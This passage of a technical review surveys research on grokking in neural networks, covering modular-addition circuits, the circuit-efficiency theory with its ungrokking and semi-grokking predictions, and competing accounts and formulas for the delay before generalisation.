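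As Zhong and colleagues varied network width and attention strength, networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms. Some combined several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm, and others did not use circles at all. Circles are therefore common across networks, but how a network uses them depends on its design. Restricted loss, one of the progress measures, keeps only waves in a + b, so in a pizza network it would average away the factor that depends on a − b and hide the pairs that the network is most likely to get wrong.

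### How many frequencies, and which

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the answer is the number that the cosets share.

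This cannot work exactly for addition modulo 113, because 113 is prime, so the group has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. They prove that a first-layer neuron whose weights follow a single wave fires only on such a set, and argue that the network finds the answer by combining approximate cosets from several frequencies.

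Their theory gives a number. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer then leads every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a lead of one tenth and a probability of 95 per cent, six frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five.

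McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention, over a wide range of prime and composite moduli, and the number did grow with the logarithm of the modulus. This extends earlier work, which had concentrated on prime moduli and a few representative networks. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception, because they learn all the available frequencies, about n/2 of them. The formula gives a number of frequencies that is sufficient but not required, and it does not predict which frequencies a network will learn or when it will grok. The idea that approximate cosets explain networks trained on other groups is still a conjecture.

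A team at Yale has come closer to predicting which frequencies a network will use. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks that add modulo 23. Each neuron starts with random weights, which are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, and ends with one frequency. For each frequency in a neuron, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D how far the two waves are out of step. Early in training, approximately,

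dα/dt = 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

while D moves towards zero. Large, well-aligned waves grow fastest, and larger waves also come into step sooner, so a small head start turns into complete dominance. If all the frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest D wins.

In principle, this means each neuron's final frequency can be predicted from its starting weights, before training. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested that something like this might be possible. Such a prediction would supply the key frequencies that the progress measures need. But the derivation assumes very small starting weights, neurons that square their input, and training on every pair, which leaves no unseen examples and so no grokking. The network also had 512 neurons and used all 11 frequencies. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied ended up using 5 of 56, and a useful forecast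 would have to identify those five.

He and colleagues also held back a quarter of the pairs and added strong weight decay, and this network grokked. The sequence differed somewhat from the one Nanda and colleagues described. The weights were still growing while the test loss fell sharply, and weight decay was already removing the weaker frequencies from each neuron. The memorised solution was itself a distorted version of the Fourier solution, which makes it harder to treat the memorising and generalising circuits as separate. The comparison is complicated by the network's design. The network sums the embeddings of its two inputs, so it must give 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same answer. With three quarters of the pairs in the training set, about three quarters of the test pairs were mirror images of pairs the network had memorised.

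One check by He and colleagues bears on the dispute over cosets. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value after training, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell. Stander and colleagues had counted the same effect in S₅ as evidence for cosets and against representations, but 23 is prime, so this network has no cosets to use. He and colleagues' explanation is that ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2 and that the x term cancels across neurons, leaving only the |x| term. The effect in S₅ may well have the same cause.

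### Curves that look like grokking

Answering "When was Barack's wife born?" from two separately learned facts is somewhat closer to what people ask of language models. The network has to retrieve Michelle, the bridge between the facts, and then look up her birth date. Boshi Wang and others studied grokking on such questions in 2024 and traced it to a circuit that recovers the bridge in the middle layers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a University of Texas at Dallas team led by a different He, examines whether the late rise in accuracy and the circuit always occur together.

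The experiment used 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities and transformers that apply the same weights in successive layers. Training included every fact by itself, but two-step questions about only 95 per cent of the facts. The test used two-step questions about the other 5 per cent.

In the basic run, the network mastered the training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge began to appear consistently in the middle layers, even for test questions. Test accuracy levelled off only after about a million steps. He and colleagues did not try to forecast anything from this, but the bridge's appearance is a natural candidate for a progress measure with a long lead time.

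Two further runs show that the circuit and the late rise in test accuracy can occur separately. In one, the team added training questions that used the held-back facts in both the first and the second reasoning step, and the same circuit formed within 300,000 training steps, without the long delay. In the other, they added only questions that used the held-back facts in the second reasoning step. Test accuracy then rose late, as in the usual description of grokking, but the correct answers did not come through a bridge in the middle layers. An alarm based on the bridge would have missed this run, and a researcher who saw only the accuracy curve would have wrongly assumed that the circuit had formed.

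He and colleagues looked for the bridge by translating the activity in each layer into the name of an entity, which could miss a bridge stored in another form. They found further evidence of the difference when they taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. Networks with the circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a question, though not as the second. Networks that had grokked without the circuit memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

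The team tested only transformers that reuse their weights, and found only one way of producing the misleading curve. Still, the result matters for attempts to induce grokking by adding training data, as Abramov and others did in 2025 for real-world multi-hop questions, because a late rise in accuracy is not enough to show that such a network has learned to reason in steps.

Grokking is harder to define in the pretraining of language models. A language model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times and never predicts it perfectly, so there is no clear moment from which to measure a delay. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2025), by Ang Lv and others, nevertheless applies the word to how models learn to copy text from their context. To show that the same mechanism occurs there, and not just a similar curve, researchers would have to identify a memorising circuit and follow its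 replacement by a generalising one.

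## Circuit efficiency and the new behaviours it predicted

Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked why a network that already answers every training example correctly would replace its memorising circuit with a generalising one. Their answer does not depend on how either circuit works, and the Fourier algorithm for modular addition serves only as an example of a generalising circuit. Their explanation is therefore much less detailed than Nanda and colleagues' account, but it predicted behaviours that nobody had reported.

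### Why weight decay favours one circuit over another

In this account, a circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. When two circuits are scaled to have equal average logits, the one with the smaller norm is more efficient.

Efficiency matters because training minimises L_data + (α/2)·‖θ‖², and the larger parameters needed for more confident answers increase the second term. If two circuits both fit the training data, the network can keep the same logits and reduce this penalty by relying more on the efficient one. Training accuracy stays at 100 per cent during the change, while test accuracy rises if the efficient circuit is the one that generalises.

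Varma and colleagues worked out how the network should divide its parameters between the circuits in a simplified model. The two circuits give identical logits on the training examples, and the network adds them together with weights w_G (generalising) and w_M (memorising). P_G and P_M are the circuits' norms when these weights equal 1. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit with weight w has norm w^(1/κ)·P. The loss is then

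L = L_data(w_G + w_M) + (α/2)·[(w_G^(1/κ)·P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ)·P_M)²]

The best division depends on κ. If κ is 2 or more, the penalty on a circuit grows no faster than its logits, and loss is lowest when all the weight is on the more efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, each additional unit of logit adds more penalty than the last, so the best solution uses both circuits but gives more weight to the efficient one. For example, with κ = 1.2 and a memorising circuit that needs twice the norm, the generalising circuit gets eight times the weight. The strength of weight decay, α, does not affect this ratio.

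### Three ingredients and a simulation

On this account, grokking requires that the task allow both a circuit that generalises and one that only memorises, and that the generalising circuit be more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested whether these three conditions are enough with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. Both tables give the right answers to the training examples, but on the test examples the table for the memorising circuit gives confident wrong answers while the other is still correct.

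Gradient descent adjusts only the weights on the two tables. The team made each weight the product of two numbers to control how fast it grows. The first number starts at zero and grows at a rate that depends on the size of the second, so a small second number makes the weight grow slowly at first.

| Setting | P_G | P_M | Second number at the start (generalising, memorising) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
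| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss falls late; the generalising weight grows appreciably only from about step 2,500 |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speed | 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | Test loss stays close to training loss throughout |

The simulation includes no run without a generalising circuit, since test loss could not fall without one. It shows that the three ingredients are sufficient to produce the familiar curves, but the team did not intend it as a quantitative model of real networks.

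The theory assumes the slow learning rather than deriving it. One possible reason, which the team took from a blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, is that a generalising circuit has several parts that are useful only together, whereas a network can memorise each example separately. Vikrant Varma, interviewed on AXRP (2024), said the slow learning was "very much left unexplained". The theory describes the state that training should reach, with little detail on how the network gets there.

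He also pointed out that the simplified model wrongly predicts that test accuracy will jump from 0 to 100 per cent when the generalising logit overtakes the memorising one. Real networks pass through intermediate values because the generalising circuit is more confident about some sums than others.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues use the amount of training data to explain why the generalising circuit is more efficient. Suppose a network has finished training on D examples, and the researcher adds one more. If the network already gets the new example right, its efficiency stays the same. If it gets the example wrong, correcting it requires extra parameter norm, so the network's efficiency falls.

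Only the norm required for memorising should rise with the dataset size D, because a generalising circuit gets every new example right and a memorising circuit gets nearly every one wrong. With a handful of examples, memorising presumably requires less norm than generalising, and the critical dataset size is where the two norms are equal. Well above that size, weight decay should favour the generalising circuit and the network should grok, while well below it the network should go on memorising.

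The argument implies that the critical size is the same for any strength of weight decay, because only the relative efficiency of the two circuits matters. It does not give a numerical value for that size.

### Measuring the cost of memorising

The first of the team's four predictions is about efficiency. To isolate memorising, they trained one-layer transformers on sums modulo 113 with random answers, which left no rule to learn. To isolate generalising, they used large training sets and kept only networks in which the Fourier algorithm produced more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits. They varied the weight decay, the random seed and the number of examples, then compared parameter norms at equal logits.

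The norm needed for memorising rose with the number of examples, while the norm needed for generalising did not. But results varied a great deal between seeds, possibly because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others. The most efficient memorising networks had smaller norms than some generalising ones.

The theory does not give a value for the critical size, but Varma and colleagues estimated it from these measurements at 500 to 1,000 examples, or 4 to 8 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Rohin Shah, one of the team, explained in written answers to the software company Arize AI that generalising networks usually had norms between 27 and 33, and that memorising networks reached that range at 500 to 1,000 examples.

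### Ungrokking

The same reasoning led the team to predict ungrokking, in which a grokked network loses its ability to generalise when it continues training on too few examples. The theory also implies that this loss will set in sharply as the smaller training set falls below the critical size (the team's second prediction), and that the final accuracy will not depend on the strength of weight decay (their third).

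Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training on only a subset and measured accuracy on the sums they had left out. Accuracy stayed high for larger subsets and fell to nearly zero for small ones. The curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost the same. Accuracy was about 70 per cent at 800 to 1,000 examples, which agreed well with the range estimated from the norms. The team repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, including combining permutations. In many of them accuracy fell, often to nearly zero, and for most the subset size at which it fell did not depend on weight decay.

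Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is a narrower effect, because the network sees no new examples and the theory predicts roughly when the loss should occur. The two overlap somewhat, because the networks had trained on every sum in the first stage, including those later used for testing. When the team grouped runs by parameter norm, final accuracy changed smoothly with the number of examples rather than falling sharply.

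### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. The fourth prediction is that a network trained from scratch there should either settle on one circuit or end with a mixture of both, depending on κ. With a mixture, test accuracy would rise late and stop partway, a pattern the team called semi-grokking.

They expected partial generalisation to be hard to find, because training is extremely slow with so little data and the critical size varies with the seed. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, hoping that the two circuits would be evenly matched in a few of them. At least 6 networks clearly ended with partial generalisation, one of them at 83 per cent test accuracy.

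Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for a while before improving. One network, trained on 1,532 sums, stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs before it reached 100 per cent. The team guessed that such networks find a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. They also suspected that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training. If so, some of the six were unfinished, rather than the stable mixtures the theory describes. The paper also mentions spikes in test accuracy during these runs, but Shah told Arize AI that a bug in the plotting code had probably caused them.

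A larger difficulty was that the critical size in the experiment depended on the network's starting weights. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70 per cent accuracy, more than twice as many as in the ungrokking experiment. The starting weights should not matter if the critical size depends only on the efficiency of the best available circuits. Networks that began with a generalising circuit also ended with lower training loss than those that began with random weights, which suggests that gradient descent does not reliably find the best solution from scratch. In an appendix, Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

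### How far these were advance predictions

Ungrokking has the best claim to being a real prediction, because it was new and several rival explanations give no reason to expect it. One such explanation is that a network groks because it eventually finds a good representation of the numbers. Another is that it drifts at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. On either account, removing training examples should not make the network abandon that solution. The independence from weight decay is also a demanding prediction, because one would naturally expect a stronger penalty to shift the balance between the circuits.

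The efficiency measurements are useful but less surprising, because they test a premise of the theory. Semi-grokking supports the theory least. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not strictly imply it, and if all 200 networks had either memorised or generalised completely, they could have concluded that κ was at least 2. Taking κ literally as the number of layers would even favour that outcome, because the transformer passes information through more than two sets of weights in succession.

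The team does not report preregistering any of the four predictions, so their own account is the only evidence of whether the theory or the experiments came first. They also say watching the strength of the two circuits during training helped them form the theory. This is normal in exploratory research and matters little for ungrokking, which was tested in a different experiment from those that led to the theory.

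None of the predictions forecasts when a network will grok. The theory implies that networks should take longer to grok with less weight decay, but Varma described this on AXRP as a retrodiction, since Power and colleagues had already reported it. The theory also doesn't explain why the delay grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. It could predict whether a network will grok, but the gap between 1,000 and 2,000 examples limits its value for networks trained from scratch.

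On the podcast, Varma proposed a further, more precise prediction. If κ is small enough, some memorising should survive even with large training sets, leaving a small gap between training and test performance. Such a gap was already known to exist, but the measured efficiencies should also predict its size for any amount of data. He had not tried this.

### The objection from grokking without weight decay

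Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as the run by Power and colleagues showed. The theory attributes the change of circuit to a penalty on parameter norm, so it cannot explain these cases as it stands. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, but conclude that it is incomplete, not wrong. They suggest that some other pressure also favours generalising circuits. Gradient descent, for instance, tends towards certain simple solutions even without an explicit penalty. If the speed of the transition depends on the sum of all such pressures, removing weight decay would slow grokking without preventing it.

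This reply is plausible, and it fits the long delays seen without weight decay. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because any case of grokking without weight decay can be attributed to an unidentified pressure. Varma agreed on AXRP that it has a testable consequence, which is that networks that grok for some other reason should also ungrok when trained on too little data. Neither he nor his colleagues had run that experiment.

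*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the proposed extension. Networks trained without weight decay for about ten million steps first generalised and then lost that ability, although the training set had not changed. The paper calls this anti-grokking and correctly notes that it falls outside the published efficiency theory, which assumes weight decay. But if gradient descent alone favoured the generalising circuit in the same way as weight decay, these networks should have kept that circuit.

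### Does weight decay affect the threshold after all?

Several later experiments seem to contradict the prediction that the critical size is independent of weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks adding modulo 97 grokked only within a narrow range of weight decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) repeatedly trained a transformer with only about 12,000 parameters. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20 to 90 per cent and then fell to zero.

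The largest of these experiments, in Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), covers 384 combinations of settings on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Kataria trained simple networks without attention for up to 150,000 steps. Nearly all grokked when weight decay was 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60 per cent did at 0.1. These results cast doubt on his conjecture that generalisation is suppressed below a critical strength of about 1.0, however long training continues. At least 105 of the 297 runs that grokked used weaker weight decay than that, and no run continued past 150,000 steps to test whether the others would grok later.

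These findings are compatible with the original prediction, which is about where training eventually ends up. Weak weight decay slows the switch from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, so more runs reach the step limit before they generalise. Very strong weight decay probably stops the network from fitting the training examples at all, a case the theory does not cover. When the number of training steps is fixed, however, the strength of weight decay helps determine whether a network groks.

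Kataria also fitted a formula to the waiting time that the efficiency theory leaves open:

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

Here T is the number of steps until test accuracy passes 95 per cent, H is the network's width, D is the fraction of the table used for training, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and λ is the strength of weight decay. Doubling the training data cuts T to about a quarter, while doubling the width cuts it by only about a fifth. The formula accounts for 73 per cent of the variation in log T among the runs that grokked.

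The formula summarizes those runs and does not follow from a theory of circuits. It has no critical size, so it gives a finite wait for any amount of data, however small. Kataria used at least 30 per cent of the table in every run, far above the critical size Varma and colleagues estimated. The formula is likely to fail for much smaller training sets.

### Later uses of the critical size

Huang, Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University varied network size as well as the amount of data in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024). Transformers of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 sums, while those of width 32 needed 4,000. Larger networks could also memorise more. The team used these two trends to make predictions about double descent, a pattern in which performance on unseen data improves, then worsens, then improves again as networks get larger.

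A very small network cannot memorise all its training examples, so it has to learn part of the rule. A somewhat larger network can memorise them all but has too little data to favour the generalising circuit. An even larger network has a lower critical dataset size, so it generalises again. Huang and colleagues therefore expected double descent with small training sets but not with large ones. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy fell to zero at widths of 24 to 40 and recovered in wider networks. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, there was no dip. They also predicted that a harder task would make the dip more pronounced, and it did when they replaced a + b with (a + b)².

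These are successful predictions about a different phenomenon, which most accounts of grokking lack. They depend on the competition between circuits and on the two measured trends. Huang and colleagues did not measure efficiency, and the original theory does not explain why the critical size would fall as networks get wider.

They also report semi-grokking, over a range of about 1,000 examples for each width. Most of the evidence is averages over 11 seeds, and an average of 50 per cent can mean that half the networks generalised fully and half not at all. Ootani looked at individual runs on a task with four input numbers and found that they ended near either chance or perfect accuracy, with little in between. This resembles the case in which the network settles on one circuit. But in his training curves for a simpler task, training accuracy was never far ahead of test accuracy, so the memorising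 circuit may never have been complete.

Ootani also found that the threshold rose with the number of possible answers. With 2,000 examples, all ten runs generalised with answers modulo 8, but only four of ten did with answers modulo 10. With 3,000 examples, all ten generalised in both cases. He describes the critical size as the mechanism behind his threshold, but he did not measure parameter norms. The efficiency theory also does not predict how the threshold should depend on the number of answers.

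### Grokking below the threshold

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) claim to refute the efficiency account directly. They used distillation, in which one network (the student) learns partly or wholly from the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The teacher had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113, and the student had to learn it modulo 107. With 20 per cent of the table and ordinary labels, the student did not generalise within 30,000 steps. With distillation it generalised quickly, even without weight decay and with a rising parameter norm.

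Whether 20 per cent is below the critical size depends on what the term means, and researchers have used it for quite different quantities.

| Source | What the threshold marks | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Equal norm for memorising and generalising | 500–1,000 |
| Varma and colleagues | About 70% accuracy after ungrokking | 800–1,000 |
| Varma and colleagues | About 70% accuracy from scratch | about 2,000 |
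| Huang and colleagues | Near-perfect accuracy from scratch, width 64 | about 3,000 |
| Singh and colleagues | No grokking from labels within 30,000 steps | about 2,860 (25% of the table) |

Twenty per cent of the table for modulus 107 is about 2,290 examples. That is more than Varma and colleagues used in any of their 200 semi-grokking runs, many of which generalised after millions of epochs. Singh and colleagues have therefore probably shown that distillation speeds up grokking where it would otherwise be slow, but they have not shown that grokking occurs where memorising is more efficient.

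Their result without weight decay confirms that a network can generalise while its norm rises. But the efficiency theory compares the norms of two circuits at equal logits, not the norm of one network at the start and end of training. Without weight decay, the training loss keeps pushing the logits up, and we would expect the norm to rise with them.

Distillation also changes what the student has to memorise, from one answer per example to the teacher's probability for every possible answer. Memorising all those probabilities may well take more parameter norm, which would lower the critical size. One could test this by training students on randomly shuffled teacher outputs and measuring the norm they need, much as Varma and colleagues did with random labels.

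## Other accounts of the delay and attempts to forecast its length

Varma and colleagues' theory predicts which circuit a network should end up with, but not how long the change takes. Other researchers have tried to explain the delay by the size of the weights, features learned late in training, and rounding errors. In 2026, several groups also tried to predict when grokking will happen. Their papers on delay formulas, warning signals and phase transitions are all preprints and may not have been peer-reviewed.

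### Weights that start too large

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues compared how training loss and test loss depend on the weight norm, the overall size of the parameters. Plotted against the norm, training loss is L-shaped, high when the norm is very small and close to zero at any larger norm. Test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. This is why a network whose weights start too large memorises long before it generalises. Weight decay shrinks the norm roughly exponentially, bringing it into the middle range in a time inversely proportional to the decay strength.

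If this is right, smaller starting weights should remove the delay, and a network should not generalise late while its norm is rising. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) lists several results that don't fit. Golechha reported in 2024 that networks trained on handwritten digits and film reviews grokked without weight decay while their norm increased. Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse part of a network generalised faster than a full network with the same norm, so the norm cannot be the only factor.

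### Features that change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to late changes in a network's features, the internal quantities from which it computes its answer. In "lazy" training, the features stay close to their random starting values and the network fits the data by recombining them, while in "rich" training the features change to suit the task. In their view, a network groks when it first memorises the training data with its initial features and only later learns better ones.

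The distinctive prediction is that rescaling the network's output can lengthen or remove the delay, because it controls how soon the features begin to change. Grokking should not require weight decay. Kumar and colleagues showed this in a two-layer network that learned a polynomial by plain gradient descent with no regularisation.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, analysed networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. They proved that such a network stays close to the fixed-feature solution until a time of about (1/λ)·ln α, where λ is the strength of weight decay and α the scale of the starting weights, and then leaves it abruptly. Their theory also implies that if the fixed-feature solution suits the task better than the later one, test accuracy should be good at first and collapse late in training.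 They constructed tasks on which this happened and called it "misgrokking".

However, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking* that the proof shows only that the network approaches a solution meeting certain conditions for optimality, and that a solution can meet those conditions without being the best one. The proof therefore does not establish that the network eventually generalises.

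### Rounding errors in the softmax

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that networks often fail to grok without weight decay because of the softmax. This standard formula turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A network that has memorised its training set can keep lowering the training loss by scaling up its weights, which changes none of its answers. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the correct logit leads the others by about 17, their exponentials are that small by comparison and can vanish from the softmax sum. The computed probability of the correct answer then becomes exactly 1, the loss becomes exactly zero, and the example no longer contributes to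 training. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, and a network that reaches it stops learning while it still relies on memorisation.

To test the idea, they replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive logits, so that the smaller terms are not lost in the sum. Networks trained with this replacement, called StableMax, grokked without weight decay. In a second intervention, they removed the part of each training step that only scales the weights, and the networks generalised quickly.

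This bears on the biggest limitation of the efficiency theory, which is that it doesn't explain grokking without weight decay. When a network never groks without weight decay, the reason may be that rounding stopped its training, rather than that it lacked a pressure towards the generalising circuit. The rounding account explains why grokking sometimes doesn't happen better than it explains how long grokking takes when it does.

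### Grokking in linear and kernel models

Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a method far simpler than any neural network and much older. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The model multiplies a fixed list of features φ(x) by adjustable parameters θ and adds up the results. It learns by gradient descent with weight decay from examples labelled by a "teacher" of the same form, with parameters θ*. Each step is

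θ ← θ − (η/n)·Σᵢ ⟨θ − θ*, φ(xᵢ)⟩·φ(xᵢ) − ηλθ

where η is the learning rate and n the number of examples. The middle term corrects errors on the training examples, and it can move θ only in directions that occur in those examples. If there are more parameters than examples, other directions are left over. Random starting values in the leftover directions do not affect the training predictions, but they spoil predictions for new inputs.

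Only the last term acts on the leftover part of θ, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at every step. The test error caused by this part is therefore multiplied by about e^(−2ηλ) per step, however quickly the training error vanishes. With ηλ = 0.0001, reducing that test error a hundredfold takes about 23,000 steps.

Xu and colleagues turned this into a complete proof that the model overfits early, keeps predicting badly for a long time, and finally generalises. The proof requires enough examples and parameters, and some mild assumptions about the features. Choosing a small enough λ makes the wait arbitrarily long. The result is a lower bound on the wait, so it doesn't predict the exact length.

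Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in Non-neural Models*, reproduced the delay without gradient descent or weight decay. They used recursive feature machines, which fit the training data exactly, measure which input directions the fitted function is most sensitive to, stretch the input along those directions, and fit again. On modular arithmetic, the training loss was zero from the first round, but test accuracy rose from near zero to perfect over later rounds.

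### Which results exclude which account

Each of these findings rules out at least one account as an explanation of every case of grokking.

| Finding | Accounts it excludes as a general explanation |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression groks with fixed features and a squared loss, so without a softmax | Late feature learning; softmax rounding |
| Recursive feature machines grok without gradient descent or weight decay | Large starting weights; softmax rounding |
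| Some networks grok while their norm rises | Large starting weights |

Grokking is defined by the curves of training and test performance, and different mechanisms can evidently produce them. We cannot tell from simpler models which mechanism operates in a transformer that adds modulo 113, so researchers have to intervene on the same kind of network. If a transformer still grokked after researchers froze its features at the moment of memorisation, the feature-learning account would be wrong for that transformer. If a transformer failed to grok under StableMax without weight decay, rounding error could not be the only obstacle.

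The accounts also overlap. Lyu and colleagues' theory combines large initial weights, weight decay and a late change in features, so evidence that a falling weight norm matters does not count against feature learning.

### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turned the falling norm into a formula for the wait:

T_grok − T_mem ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

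T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which training accuracy and test accuracy, respectively, reach 99 per cent. V_mem is the squared weight norm at memorisation, and V* is its value when the network begins to generalise. Plain gradient descent would shrink the squared norm at a rate of 2ηλ per step once the gradients are small. AdamW, the optimiser the team used, shrinks it more slowly, and the constant κ corrects for this. κ has to be measured, because nobody has derived it from the optimiser's settings.

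The team estimated both constants from ten runs in one setting (modulus 97, η = 0.001, λ = 1), with κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501. In that setting, V_mem is about 11,800 for a one-layer transformer, so the formula gives a wait of about 3,080 steps. The transformers memorised at around step 200 and grokked at around step 3,000.

They then applied the same constants to 46 runs in 15 other settings, where the formula was off by 23.3 per cent on average. The results are clearer when the runs are grouped by what had changed.

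| Change from the original setting | Runs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate or weight decay | 26 | 17.7% |
| Network without attention (and different weight decay) | 8 | about 19% |
| Modulus | 12 | about 38% |

The result for learning rate and weight decay is about as good as it could be, since grokking times in the original setting vary by about 20 per cent between seeds. The errors for other moduli range from 9.5 per cent at 89 to 69.5 per cent at 53. The test on networks without attention is weaker than it looks, because four of the ten runs used to fit the constants were on such networks. The team measured κ at 0.37 and 0.175 for two versions of a two-layer transformer. Using 0.252 instead would make the predicted wait about 47 per cent too long for the first and 31 per cent too short for the second, even if V* were right.

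Much of the formula's success comes from the product ηλ, and Liu and colleagues had already reported that the wait is inversely proportional to weight decay. One can check this with a cruder rule that ignores the norm and divides the original setting's 3,000 steps by the factor by which ηλ changes. In the nine settings with different learning rates or weight decay, this rule misses the median grokking times by about 23 per cent on average. That error is not strictly comparable with the formula's, since one uses medians and the other single runs, but measuring the norm seems to improve the forecast only modestly over using the training settings alone.

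Even the dependence on ηλ may not hold everywhere. In Kataria's fitted formula, the waiting time is inversely proportional to η^0.50 λ^0.64, whereas both exponents are 1 in Truong and colleagues' formula. Truong and colleagues also did not vary the share of the table used for training, which greatly affects the delay when data are scarce.

The formula's one strength as a forecast is that it needs no measurements from the run after memorisation, so the prediction is available for almost the entire delay. It does need constants from completed runs in a similar setting, and the authors accept that the prediction is not made wholly ahead of training. All 46 test runs grokked, so the formula is also untested as a way to predict whether a run will grok. Even for a network with too little data ever to generalise, it would predict a finite delay as long as V_mem was above V*.

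### Does the falling norm cause grokking?

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* also reports interventions at the moment of memorisation. Three transformers trained without intervention all grokked. The team held the norm constant in three others and switched off weight decay in another three, and none of these six grokked within 30,000 steps.

The results of another intervention fit the formula less well. The team multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at memorisation, which cut the squared norm by 19 per cent. According to the formula, grokking should have come about 420 steps sooner. It came a median of 80 steps later, with an uncertainty range from 353 steps sooner to 419 steps later. There were only three runs, but the predicted speed-up lies just outside that range.

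The team argues that the weights must also change direction, which rescaling does not make them do. In the networks that grokked, the weights had turned by about 47 degrees since memorisation, compared with only about 12 degrees in those with a frozen norm or no weight decay. A constant measured at modulus 89 also predicts the critical angle at modulus 97 to within one degree. However, the team had already measured that angle, and knowing how far the weights must turn is not enough to predict when they will reach it.

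*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, which shares three authors with the first-passage paper, reports a more informative version of the frozen-norm experiment. The team trained small networks without attention to add modulo 59. When the team did not constrain the weight norm, these networks grokked once it had fallen to about 54.6. This value varied by only 1 to 2 per cent when the team changed the share of the addition table used for training. In other runs, the team rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple, ρ, of that value.

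| Held norm, as a multiple of the usual value (ρ) | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at whichever norm the team held them at, so grokking does not wait for one particular value. But the norm strongly affects how long it takes. Between 0.85 and 1.15 the times follow

T_grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

to a close approximation, which means that raising the held norm by a tenth of its usual value roughly doubles the wait. Above about 1.25 the wait grows more slowly than this. In runs limited to 20,000 steps, the networks held at 1.30 would have seemed unable to generalise.

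The frozen transformers in the first-passage paper may also have needed more than 30,000 steps to generalise. Their norm stayed near 109, more than twice the value of about 50 at which the transformers normally began to generalise. The results also count against a strict threshold in the account of large starting weights. Networks started with smaller weights still grokked at about the usual time, because their norm drifted back towards its usual value. The norm matters when something holds it high throughout training, which does not happen in ordinary training.

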